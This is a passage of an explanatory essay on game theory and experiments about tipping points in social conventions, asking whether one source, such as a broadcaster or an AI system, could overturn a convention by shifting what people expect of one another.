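# How hard established conventions are to overturn by changing what people expect of one another

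## Conventions, mutual expectations and the case that they are hard to shift

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because each expects the others to follow it, even though another pattern would have worked about as well. For example, Americans drive on the right by convention and the British drive on the left. Money, languages and dress codes work in much the same way. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume also explained property, promises and government as conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

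If expectations hold such a pattern in place, someone who can change what people expect of one another might overturn it without changing any law or price. The optimistic view is that no single source of information, such as a broadcaster, a government or a widely used AI system, could realistically do this alone to a well-established convention. The argument for this view has five premises, which rely on some terms that need defining first.

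### Lewis's account of convention

Most later work on conventions starts from the American philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which built on the economist Thomas Schelling's study of coordination problems. In a coordination problem, two or more people must each choose an action, and the best choice for each depends on what the others choose. Their interests mostly coincide, and there are at least two ways for them to match up. For example, drivers sharing a two-lane road care little whether they keep left or right, but they risk a collision unless they all do the same. So each driver picks a side by guessing what the rest will do. Tradesmen deciding what to accept as payment are in the same position. A tradesman who takes what others refuse is left with something he can't spend, and one who refuses what others take annoys his customers needlessly. So he accepts gold, banknotes,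 wampum or goats, depending on which he thinks he can spend.

Two drivers who meet on the road play the simplest version of the game. In each cell the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, both left and both right. In either one, a driver who changes lane alone sees their payoff fall from 1 to 0, so neither driver has a reason to move first. Game theorists call any state in which nobody gains by changing alone a Nash equilibrium. Lewis's term, coordination equilibrium, is stricter. It requires that nobody would be better off if any one person, whether themselves or someone else, had acted otherwise. Driving meets this condition because a driver who keeps right wants the oncoming driver to keep right too. A looser sense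 of the term, which covers more of political life, requires only that everyone does best by acting as the others do.

Real drivers are never quite certain of each other. If A gives probability p to B's keeping right, then keeping right is worth p to him and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so he should keep right whenever p is above one half. Different payoffs can move that threshold a long way. In one of Lewis's examples, both players get 3 if they match on the first option and 1 if they match on the second. If they fail to match, the one who chose the first option gets −26 and the other gets 0. A player who gives probability p to his partner's choosing the first option should choose it too only if 3p − 26(1 − p) is greater than 1 − p, which means that p must exceed 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure that his partner will choose the first option should therefore still choose the second, even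 though both would prefer to match on the first.

Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has five clauses: (1) everyone conforms to the regularity; (2) everyone expects everyone else to conform; (3) people have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; (4) everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do; and (5) there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that would meet the same conditions if people had settled on it. All this must also be common knowledge, a term explained below. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. The second helps explain why it lasts, because each time people conform, they add to everyone's experience of conformity, so everyone expects more of it and has a reason to continue. Lewis described the result as "metastable" and thought it could persist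 indefinitely.

### Habits and social norms

Some regularities look like conventions but respond differently when expectations change. Tooth brushing, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), is a habit. People don't do it because others do, and someone who came to believe that his neighbours had all stopped would presumably carry on. Keyboard layouts are a mixed case. A typist gains from sticking to one layout even if all his friends use another, and Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, describes this as a coordination game that a person plays with himself. His main example comes from relativity theory, where physicists can write a certain quantity with either of two sign conventions. Both give identical predictions, and both remain in use. In the papers they write alone, physicists tend to keep to their own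 preferred sign whatever the research area. Such habits can sustain a practice even after the expectations that once supported it have gone.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they both expect others to follow it and believe that others think people should follow it. Those who break a norm can expect disapproval or worse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that social sanctions keep in place.

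Lewis thought that the highway patrol made no important difference to which side of the road people drive on. If he expected other drivers to be on the left, he would drive there too, whatever the fine, and so would almost everyone else. He said much the same about legal tender laws. Some critics, including the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, object that he left out something essential, since conventions concern what people should do as well as what they do. Lewis's answer was that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against his own preferences and everybody else's, and so invites reproach. Gilbert replies that this tendency does not make normativity part of what a convention is. Both sides agree, however, that people often come to disapprove of those who break an old convention. This matters more for overturning conventions than the dispute over the definition,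 because anyone who wants to replace one may have to change what people think others will tolerate as well as what they think others will do.

### What people believe and what they think others believe

A private belief is what a person thinks is true or good. A second-order belief is what a person thinks others believe or will do. (Lewis calls an expectation about someone's action first-order, and only an expectation about someone's expectation second-order.) In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may hold the mistaken second-order belief that no one else knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor has told him he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows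 that, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. If each student would leave only if others did too, the remark could lead them all to leave without changing anyone's private belief about the instructor. Public rituals can work in the same way.

### Authority as an equilibrium

Obedience to a government can be understood as a convention. Thomas Hobbes traced government to a contract. Hume objected that contracts and promises themselves rest on convention, so they cannot explain where convention comes from. He held that promising and government each grew out of convention separately. In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" he wrote that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Gene Sharp, the twentieth-century American theorist of nonviolent action, drew the practical conclusion that a ruler's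 power comes from the cooperation of officials, soldiers and ordinary subjects, and fails when enough of them withdraw it. A soldier obeys partly because he expects his comrades to obey, and to arrest him if he does not. That threat is real, but it depends on comrades who obey for the same reason.

Authority fits Lewis's strict definition of convention badly, because the parties to a Lewis convention want each other to conform, while a subject who hates the regime would be delighted to see others disobey. His obedience fits only the looser sense of coordination equilibrium. His position resembles that of the hunters in Rousseau's story, who can catch a stag if they all stay with the hunt but go hungry if they stay and someone else leaves. In the usual two-person version, a hunter who goes for stag gets 2 if the other joins him and 0 if not, while a hunter who goes for hare gets 1 either way.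 Both hunting hare is an equilibrium, although both would do better if they switched to stag together.

### What the optimistic claim covers

An engineered shift in expectations is a deliberate attempt to change what people think others will do, without first changing the underlying payoffs. A broadcaster who falsely reports that half the shops in town have stopped taking banknotes is attempting one, whereas a government that triples the fine for driving on the left is changing the payoffs. An example from Lewis gives a reason to take such attempts seriously. Suppose one friend tells another a story about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, and the next day the two friends lose each other in the same way. Both may well go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true or either of them believed it. But these friends had no settled habit of meeting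 somewhere else, whereas people who follow a well-established convention already have a settled habit.

A convention counts as well established if nearly everyone follows it, has followed it long enough to see many others do so, and expects this to continue. The physicists' choice of sign does not qualify, because the profession has never settled on one. Neither does sending thank-you notes after dinner in Gilbert's example of a circle where few people still do it. A single source is anything that one person or organisation controls, however many channels carry the message. A newspaper is a single source, and so is a ministry of information with forty radio stations. An AI system that holds millions of separate conversations is also a single source if one company trains and instructs it.

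### The argument in five premises

1. A convention flips only if many people come to expect that many others will change.
2. Brief disturbances fade, and people return to the old convention.
3. One source persuades few people.
4. People check what they are told.
5. People learn what others will do mainly from those they deal with.

The conclusion is that no single source, including an AI system, can realistically overturn a well-established convention by deliberately changing what people expect of one another, though none of the premises makes this impossible.

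The first premise follows from the payoffs, and its strength depends on them. Lewis imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each of them sends him $10, but who will keep the money he receives if even one man fails to pay. Lewis thinks it practically certain that the millionaire will never have to pay, whatever the men do to build confidence in each other. Few changes of convention need unanimity, however. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2010) describes a stag hunt in a large population, where everyone ends up cooperating if the initial share of cooperators is above a threshold and nobody does if it is below. How much the first premise protects a convention depends on where that threshold lies.

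Lewis's self-feeding loop supports the second premise, as does the economist Robert Sugden's view that an established convention can resist invasion by a few people who act differently. But old norms often collapse abruptly, as the one that let people smoke in public without asking permission did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such sudden changes as poorly understood. The premise is plausible for small, short disturbances, but it does not yet specify how large or how long a disturbance must be to stop the old convention from coming back.

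Lewis's drivers also illustrate the fifth premise. A man who has driven all around the United States and seen only people keeping right infers that the stranger coming towards him has seen the same, although the two may never have passed the same car. A report that Americans now drive on the left would contradict everything he has seen on the road. Not all conventions give people so much first-hand evidence. Gautheron found that physicists' preferred signs imperfectly matched those of their co-authors, and that both direct contact and influences from outside the network of contacts helped to align them. Whether the "mainly" in the premise is right therefore has to be tested for each convention.

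The third and fourth premises chiefly concern private beliefs. The third is about whether a source can change what people themselves think, and the fourth is about whether they examine its claims first. The first, second and fifth concern expectations. The fourth partly applies to expectations too, since anyone told that the whole town has started driving on the left can look out of the window. But it is much harder to check what others would do if they thought the rest were willing. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed said that he would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. No one needed to persuade these landlords to accept unmarried couples. If people were already willing to abandon a convention but doubted that others were, evidence that people are hard to persuade would do little to show that the convention was hard to overturn.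 That case would have to rest on the premises about expectations.

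## How many people must change before a convention flips

The share of people who must change before a convention flips depends on what each person gains by matching the others. Suppose that two people who meet each get a if they both follow the old convention, b if they both follow the new one, and nothing if they differ. Someone who expects a share q of the people he meets to have switched can expect qb on average from the new convention and (1 − q)a from the old one. Switching pays once qb is greater than (1 − q)a, that is, once

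q > a / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold, the share of others who must switch, or be expected to switch, before switching becomes the better choice. If the two conventions are equally good, like driving on the left and driving on the right, then a = b = 1 and the threshold is one half. The threshold falls to one quarter if the new convention is worth three times as much as the old (a = 1, b = 3), and rises to three quarters if the old one is worth three times as much as the new (a = 3, b = 1).

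This version assumes that a mismatch is equally bad for both people. Often it isn't, and the threshold is then E / (E + S), where E is the loss from switching too early and S is the loss from staying too long. In Lewis's game with the −26 payoff, E is 27 and S is 3, which gives the 90 per cent found earlier. So a new convention can be much better for everyone and still have a very high threshold, if those who try it early lose enough.

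The q in the formula is an expectation, so nobody needs to have switched already. A shopkeeper who believes that 60 per cent of his customers have given up banknotes has the same reason to refuse banknotes whether or not he is right. But if most of his customers still use them, he will find out that afternoon.

### Risk dominance

Game theorists call an action risk-dominant if it is the best choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to choose either option. In the simple game, such a person expects b/2 from the new convention and a/2 from the old, so the new one is risk-dominant if b is greater than a. A new convention is risk-dominant exactly when its tipping threshold is below one half, because both conditions mean that switching is worthwhile for someone who expects half of the others to switch.

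The risk-dominant convention is not always the one that people would prefer everyone to follow. In Lewis's game, a player who thinks his partner is equally likely to choose either option expects −11.5 from the option that yields 3 if both choose it, and 0.5 from the option that yields 1 if both choose it, so the worse option is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag and hunting hare each have an expected payoff of 1 at even odds, so neither is risk-dominant, although both hunters would rather have the stag.

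Some economists have used risk dominance to predict which convention a population will end up with if its members occasionally make random mistakes. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler note in *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017) that risk dominance predicted less well in a 1996 experiment by Friedman than these economists' models implied. Friedman's players often departed from the prevailing choice on purpose, hoping to persuade the others to join them in a better one. A population whose members do this is easier to move to a new convention than one whose members only make mistakes.

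### Granovetter's hundred people

So far everyone has had the same threshold. In a 1978 article on collective behaviour, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter asked what happens when thresholds differ. He imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and then the person with threshold 2 joins them both. This continues until all hundred are rioting.

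If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51.

The average threshold is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a convention is. In a third crowd, one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 all have a threshold of 10. The average is only 9.9, so its members are on the whole much readier to riot than Granovetter's, but it too stops at one rioter. Whether a riot spreads depends on whether there is a gap in the chain of thresholds. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) give a less contrived example in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*. If a hundred people have thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25, a single instigator can set off the rest only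 if the thresholds vary enough, with a standard deviation of at least 12.2.

Wiedermann and colleagues think it is difficult, if not impossible, to work out the individual thresholds in the model without knowing a great deal about people's characteristics and how they interact. They also object that, with the distributions theorists usually assume, the model predicts that either nobody or everybody will act. They therefore add some people who will certainly act and others who never will, which allows a cascade to stop partway.

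Granovetter's crowd complicates the first premise of the optimistic argument, that a convention flips only if many people come to expect that many others will change. The person with threshold 1 will join once he sees one other person rioting, even if he doesn't expect a large riot, and that expectation builds as people join. A source that wanted to start a cascade might therefore have to move only one person, if it found the right one in the right crowd, but in practice it couldn't tell the first crowd from the second. This protects conventions better against deliberate attempts to flip them than against accidents. Many conventions also differ from the riot in that no one has a threshold near 0. Hardly anyone wants to be the only person driving on the left, for example.

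### The 25 per cent experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a committed minority, a group who follow the new convention whatever the others do, has to be to overturn an established one. Earlier estimates of the critical share ranged from 10 per cent, in simulations of linguistic conventions, to 30 or even 40 per cent, in studies of women in corporate leadership and other male-dominated settings.

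The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but no tally for the group. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates, whom the players could not tell apart from anyone else, then all began typing the same new name and never stopped.

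In five groups the confederates made up 21 per cent of the population or less, and the old name survived in all five. A few players switched to the new name but later went back, and by the final round only 6 per cent of the ordinary players, on average, were using it. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and the new name won a majority every time. One of these groups had only one more confederate than a group in which the new name failed.

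Both names paid the same, so the formula gives a threshold of one half, but a quarter was enough. The model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data explains why. In it, each player remembers his last M encounters and chooses the name he met most often in them. With M at about 12, the model predicted about 80 per cent of the players' choices. If a quarter of the people a player meets use the new name, there is about a one in seventy chance that at least seven of his last twelve partners used it. So an ordinary player occasionally meets enough of them to conclude that the new name has become the usual one. While he uses it, he adds to the minority, which makes other players more likely to switch too. Below the threshold, such converts go back to the old name before they have brought over enough others to flip the convention.

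The more encounters players remember, the less likely it is that most of them were with the minority by chance. In the simulations that Centola and colleagues describe in their supplement, the threshold rises from 24.2 per cent when players remember 12 encounters to about 40 per cent when they remember 100. A minority of 25 per cent would almost never account for more than half of 100 encounters, whereas a minority of 40 per cent would do so about one time in sixty. Population size makes little difference, as the threshold stays at 24.2 per cent from 1,000 to 100,000 people.

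In the simulations, payoffs also affect how large the committed minority must be. A player who has met the old name in 60 per cent of recent encounters and the new one in 40 per cent will still choose the new one if its payoff is twice as large, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. With that advantage, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent is enough. If players are biased towards the old name, the minority has to be larger, but only marginally, according to Centola and colleagues.

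They also warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure and that people outside the laboratory may be emotionally committed to what they already do. The players had no reason to care what the face was called, and their convention was new when the confederates began. Someone who has driven on the right for thirty years has far more experience to weigh against a few odd encounters. Judging by the model, the threshold for such a convention would be closer to 40 per cent than to 25 if people draw on that much of their experience. If they mostly go by the last few weeks, the convention's age would matter less.

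### A quarter of the people, in every encounter

The experiment shows that a convention can be overturned even if most people start out following it. Three quarters of the group did nothing to bring about the change and had no reason to want it, but they went along with it.

A committed minority of a quarter has to act against the convention in every encounter, at a loss to its members. At the start, a player who insisted on the new name in a group with 25 per cent confederates would have matched one partner in four and lost an average of 5 cents a round, while those who kept to the old name gained an average of 5 cents. The confederates could ignore these losses because they were part of the experiment. Real people who want to change a convention have to keep accepting losses until it flips, without knowing whether it will.

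A message that reaches a quarter of a population creates a committed minority smaller than a quarter. If everyone in a city heard that shops were about to stop taking cash and 5 per cent acted on it, that minority would be well below the sizes that failed in the experiment, and it would shrink as some people returned to cash after their first refused payment. The experiment shows how many people have to change, while the optimistic argument's third premise, that one source persuades few people, concerns how many a source can recruit.

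A source could get round this by supplying the minority itself. Centola and colleagues suggest applying their findings to governments that place hidden participants in online discussions, as researchers have reported of China's so-called 50 Cent Party. In a forum where nobody can check who anyone is, each false account, whether run by a person or by software, counts as one more person behaving differently. Supplying a quarter of the accounts in a small forum might not be expensive, though supplying a quarter of the cars on the road would be.

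### When most people want the change

In the naming experiment, both options were equally good. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020; journal version 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied conventions that most of the group had come to dislike. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, the players met in random pairs and each chose blue or green.

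In the 2017 draft, a player received 30 points for choosing his preferred colour and 20 for the other. If he and his partner chose different colours, he also lost 4 points for every person in the group who had chosen the other colour. Everyone preferred blue at first, so blue became the norm. In each period from the second on, each player who still preferred blue had a 10 per cent chance of permanently changing his preference to green. By period 8 a majority could be expected to prefer green, and by period 24 more than 90 per cent. All the players knew this from the start.

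Anyone who wanted green still had a strong reason to wait. The first person to choose it would meet a blue partner and lose 4 points for each of the 19 others, ending up with −46 instead of the 20 he would have got by choosing blue. His partner would lose only 4 points.

Andreoni and colleagues write the tipping threshold as 0.5 − 0.5b/p, where b is the extra amount a player gets from choosing the colour he prefers (not the b of the earlier formula) and p is the largest penalty he can incur for differing from the group. If a share q of the others choose green, a player who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays (1 − q)p, so his expected penalty is (1 − q)²p. If he chooses blue, it is q²p. The expected penalty for green is therefore larger by (1 − 2q)p, and a player who prefers green does better choosing it once b is greater than that, which happens when q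 is above the threshold.

In the baseline condition, b was 10 and p was 76, which gives a threshold of about 43 per cent. Raising the payoff for green from 30 to 50 raised b to 30 and lowered the threshold to 30 per cent. Cutting the penalty from 4 points to 1 per person lowered p to 19 and the threshold to just under 24 per cent, which the researchers report as 23. The table gives the results for all nine conditions, each with six societies.

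| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Preference Poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public Awareness | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for instigators | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Fast Feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

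In the baseline societies, the share choosing green never rose above 20 per cent, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their work. Nearly everyone wanted to change, and everyone could work this out, but they stayed with blue until the experiment ended.

A player may be willing to lose points now if he thinks that this will bring the change forward, which could explain why a threshold of 43 per cent was out of reach and one of 30 per cent was easy to reach. Andreoni and colleagues represent this belief with γ, the number of rounds by which a player thinks his own defection will hasten the change. His personal threshold is then 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. He will go first only if this falls to zero, which requires him to believe that he will save the group 6.6 rounds in the baseline (43 per cent) condition, but only 1.5 rounds in the 30 per cent condition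 and 0.9 in the 23 per cent condition. The researchers estimate from their data that γ averages 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. These estimates imply that roughly one player in two hundred would go first in the baseline condition and about half would in the 30 per cent condition.

In their simulations, change is nearly certain when the tipping threshold is below 35 per cent and quickly becomes very unlikely above it. The model correctly classified 23 of the 24 societies in the four conditions that varied the threshold. The researchers had partly fitted it to the same societies, but a version fitted to half of the conditions also predicted the others well, which is more convincing evidence. The 35 per cent figure is how high the tipping threshold can be before too few people volunteer to go first, not counting anyone whom an outside party has planted in the group. It is a different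 quantity from Centola and colleagues' 25 per cent.

Perhaps most discouragingly, the societies that could choose their own penalties did badly. Players who still preferred blue set high penalties to deter the others. Many who preferred green then did the same to avoid a messy transition, and players who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise their own. People can therefore help enforce an established norm even when they would like to be rid of it.

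### What one public signal did

Two of the conditions come close to a direct test of the optimistic claim, because they tried to change what players expected of each other and left the payoffs alone. In Preference Poll, the players said in period 14 which colour they would like the group to choose from then on. By that time about three quarters of them could be expected to prefer green. Everyone saw the totals and then made a choice. Five of the six societies changed, against none in the baseline. In Public Awareness, the instructions told players which colour most people had actually preferred in each period in other societies, and four of six changed. (The VoxEU summary gives ten societies out of twelve for the two conditions together, one more than the working paper.)

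Players could have worked out most of the information in either signal, since they already knew how fast preferences were changing. But the poll gave them a common starting point. Each player now knew how many people wanted green, knew that the others had seen the same totals, and could guess that they would act at the same time, so nobody had to go first. Faster information alone did not have this effect. In Fast Feedback, players learned immediately what the whole group had chosen, and only one society changed. In the others, people tried to start a change less often than in the baseline, apparently because they could see right away that almost everyone was still choosing blue.

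One announcement flipped the convention in most of the groups that received it, even though no one had recruited a committed minority beforehand. This counts against the conclusion that no single source can flip a convention by changing expectations. Each condition had only six societies, but the difference between none flipping and five flipping is hard to attribute to chance.

But the signal worked under favourable conditions. It was true, it came from an experimenter the players had no reason to doubt, it reached all twenty at once, and most of them already wanted what it pointed towards. If the group had been content with blue, an honest poll would have shown that. None of the nine conditions included a false poll. Under the formula, one could work. For a player who prefers blue, b is −10, so his threshold is about 57 per cent, and if he believed that more people than that were about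 to choose green, he would do best to choose it too. But he would have to believe this even though he preferred blue himself, and despite everything he had seen the group do.

Delay also seems to make discussion less effective. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, put 195 participants in groups of five. Keeping the old norm paid 100 points, while choosing the new one paid 120 if enough others chose it and 20 otherwise. The researchers then made the benefits of change uncertain or paid them a week late, to imitate norms such as footbinding, where parents who broke with the custom would learn only years later whether their daughter could marry. Delay made change less likely, and so did requiring three members rather than one to choose the new norm. Communication helped players coordinate on what to do now, but not necessarily when it was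 very uncertain whether change would follow. The poll in the colour experiment had the advantage that everyone could act on it within a minute.

### Conventions that mark a group

The choices in all these experiments were names, colours or letters. Outside the laboratory, following a convention often shows which group a person belongs to. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, studied how this affects tipping, using 805 Americans in 68 groups around the 2020 presidential election. Each group was all Democrats or all Republicans. Players earned 200 points for matching their partner's choice and 50 for not matching, whichever option they chose, so the threshold was one half.

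Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members. These players now got 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did, which was more than they could earn by sticking with the group's choice. In some groups the options were the symbols @ and #, and in others they were a picture of a triumphant Joe Biden and a picture of a triumphant Donald Trump. The payoffs were the same in both versions.

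The groups that used symbols tipped to the new convention. By the last period, about 94 per cent of the players with the new payoffs had switched, as had about 76 per cent of those whose payoffs had not changed. The groups that used pictures had all first settled on their own party's candidate, so switching meant choosing the opponent's picture. Only about 66 per cent of the players with the new payoffs switched, even though staying lost them at least 150 points each time, and about 22 per cent of those whose payoffs had not changed did so. These groups settled on neither convention, and their players kept mismatching until the end.

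The 66 per cent amount to about a third of each group. In the naming experiment, a smaller share of committed people was enough to win over everyone else. Here a third of the group acted differently for money, and players could see this in a tally of ten people's choices each period, but most of the others still refused to follow. In effect the pictures changed the payoffs, because a Republican who chose the triumphant Biden lost something that the points did not measure. The effect is probably near its strongest here, because Ehret and colleagues recruited people who felt warmly about one candidate and coldly about the other, in the weeks around an election. Most conventions, such as driving on the right, do not signal which party a person supports.

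People's sense of identity can also affect how they respond to whoever is asking for the change. Ehret and colleagues recall that a council of local male leaders in Kenya's Meru District banned female genital cutting in the 1950s. People apparently saw the leaders as puppets of the colonisers, and the ban seems to have made people more committed to the practice as a mark of their identity. Calls for change from a source that people associate with an opposing group may therefore raise the threshold for overturning a convention.

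## Why a convention can outlast the shock that disturbs it

The tipping threshold doesn't determine whether people will switch back once the cause of the switch is gone, and often they don't. Economists call this dependence on history hysteresis, meaning that the conditions that overturn a state differ from those that would restore it.

Suppose two people who meet each get 1 if they both use cash, b if they both use a payment app, and nothing if they differ. One person in ten is a contrarian who does the opposite of what most people did the day before. While cash is the convention, everyone else can expect to meet an app user one time in ten. By the threshold formula, they do better by switching to the app only if 0.1 is greater than 1/(1 + b), so b must exceed 9.

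Once the app has taken over, the contrarians use cash and everybody else uses the app. People are better off going back to cash only if 0.9 is less than 1/(1 + b), which means b must fall below 1/9. When b is between 1/9 and 9, either convention can last, and which one people follow depends on which they followed before. If b is normally 2 and a month-long government subsidy for the app raises it to 10, the town will switch to the app and keep using it after the subsidy ends.

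The range is narrower when more people go against the majority, so a town with many contrarians is easier to move in either direction. If three in ten people are contrarians, the town switches from cash to the app when b rises above 2.33, and from the app to cash when b drops below 0.43.

### A false report about what others will do

Deliberately changing people's expectations does not change b. Suppose that b is 1, so the threshold is one half, that 10 per cent of the town uses the app, and that people normally expect to see today what they saw yesterday. One morning a broadcaster falsely announces that 60 per cent of the town will use the app that day. If everyone believes this, every cash user switches. The next day they remember seeing the app everywhere, so they keep using it. If the broadcaster had claimed 40 per cent, cash users would have stayed with cash even if they believed him,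 and a day later they would again expect 10 per cent.

But not everyone will believe the broadcaster. If 40 per cent of the cash users do, 46 per cent of the town uses the app that day, made up of the 10 per cent who already used it and 40 per cent of the other 90. The people who switched find that most of the town still uses cash, and they go back to it. The new convention lasts only if more than 44 per cent of the cash users believe the report. If the app were four times as good as cash, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and it would be enough for just over 11 per cent of the cash users to believe the report.

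People with longer memories are harder to shift from a convention. Suppose they base their expectations on average app use over the last twelve days. Even if the whole town believes the report and uses the app for a day, the average rises only to 17.5 per cent, and everyone returns to cash unless they still believe the broadcaster the next morning. The broadcaster would have to convince the whole town for six days in a row before people's own experience was enough to keep them using the app. If people averaged over a hundred days, it would take fifty.

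The optimistic argument's second premise, that brief disturbances fade, therefore holds when too few people believe a report or when people believe it too briefly. But the disturbance doesn't fade if the report takes the town past the threshold and keeps it there until people can see the change for themselves.

This example assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (2025), Koh, Li and Uzui study people who have to learn them, such as traders deciding whether to attack a currency. A trader who attacks gets θ, which measures how weak the central bank is, plus the share of traders who attacked in the previous period. A trader who holds back gets a fixed amount c. If c is 1 and θ is 0.4, attacking is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent attacked last time. If all the traders knew these values and 70 per cent attacked at first, everyone would attack in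 every later period.

But the traders don't know θ, and each receives private evidence about it over time. Koh and colleagues prove that if the traders learn slowly, the initial attack eventually dies out and they end up with the risk-dominant action, whatever happened at the start. Learning is slow if the precision of each trader's estimate grows more slowly than the square of time, as it does in the ordinary case where a trader gets one equally good piece of evidence per period. If learning is faster, as when traders meet at random and share everything they know, an initial attack can sustain itself.

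Roughly, while opinions still differ, an undecided trader thinks that about half of the others were keener to attack than he was, so he does what is best if half of them attack. If opinions converge quickly enough, he can be confident that nearly everyone attacked. People who learn quickly from one another may therefore be easier to move permanently to a new convention than people who learn slowly and alone.

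### How long a flip by accident would take

Conventions might also flip without any outside shock, if enough people happened to make the same mistake at once. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population that moves towards whichever action currently has the highest payoff, except that its members occasionally choose at random. Peyton Young analysed a similar process that year, in which people also know only part of what others have done in the past.

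Suppose the old convention is worth 1 to people who coordinate on it and the new one is worth 1.5, which puts the threshold for switching at 40 per cent. In each round, everyone chooses what would have been best given what the whole group did in the previous round, but has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the other option by mistake. The old convention falls once more than 40 per cent of the group make that mistake in the same round.

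| Group size | Mistakes needed in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 600 rounds |
| 20 | 9 | about 17,000 rounds |
| 50 | 21 | about 270 million rounds |

If the group of fifty played once a day, it would wait about 740,000 years for enough mistakes to overturn the convention. The share of mistakes needed hardly changes with the size of the group. But a share so far above the average of 10 per cent becomes much less likely as the group grows, just as seventy heads in a hundred coin tosses are much less likely than seven in ten.

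Going back is harder still, because seven of the ten people would have to return to the old option in the same round, which would take about 110,000 rounds on average. In the long run, the group therefore spends more than 99 per cent of its rounds in the new convention, and this share approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer. Game theorists call such a convention stochastically stable. With two options, it is the risk-dominant one, because leaving it takes more mistakes than reaching it.

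This prediction depends on people being equally prone to mistakes under both conventions. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Bergin and Lipman showed that any stable convention can win in the long run if the rates of mistakes differ in the right way. People are also less likely to make a mistake when they expect to lose more by it. In the example, the first person to try the new option expects to lose 1, but once 20 per cent have tried it, the next expects to lose only 0.5. In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) analysed large populations whose members behave this way and may have several alternatives to choose from. They found that the most likely way out of a convention is for everyone who leaves it to make the same mistake, choosing the same new option. A source that only turned people against the old convention could leave them scattered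 among several replacements, none of which would reach its threshold.

The long waits also depend on people making their mistakes independently. Someone who persuaded 21 of the fifty to try the new option on the same day would achieve at once what would take hundreds of thousands of years by chance. These models therefore explain why a large population can stay in a worse convention for a very long time, but their waiting times don't show how long a convention would survive an organised attempt to overturn it.

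The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that, even without an organiser, the wait can be much shorter if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the fifty people form a ring, each meeting only the person on either side, and the threshold is still 40 per cent. If two neighbours try the new option by mistake in the same round, each has one partner in two who uses it, so both carry on. The people on either side of the pair now each have one such partner as well, so they join in, and the new convention spreads round the ring. In every round, the chance that at least one pair of neighbours makes this mistake together is better than one in three.

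This complicates the fifth premise, that people learn what others will do mainly from those they deal with. Such learning makes it harder for a message to move everyone at once, but it can also let a convention spread from very few people, provided the convention is risk-dominant. If people needed 60 per cent of their partners to follow the convention before they would follow it themselves, one partner in two would not be enough, and the original pair would give it up.

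### Large shocks and the risk-dominant action

Economies sometimes switch abruptly between equilibria, as in a bank run or a currency crisis. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, asked what triggers such switches. In their model, each person decides whether to invest. Staying out pays nothing. Investing pays x + A − 1, where x is the person's own return, which depends on economic conditions, and A is the share of people who invest. Investing is worthwhile if A is above 1 − x. Someone whose x is above 1 should invest even if nobody else does, and someone whose x is below 0 should stay out even if everyone else invests. If everyone has the same, publicly known x between 0 and 1, then everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

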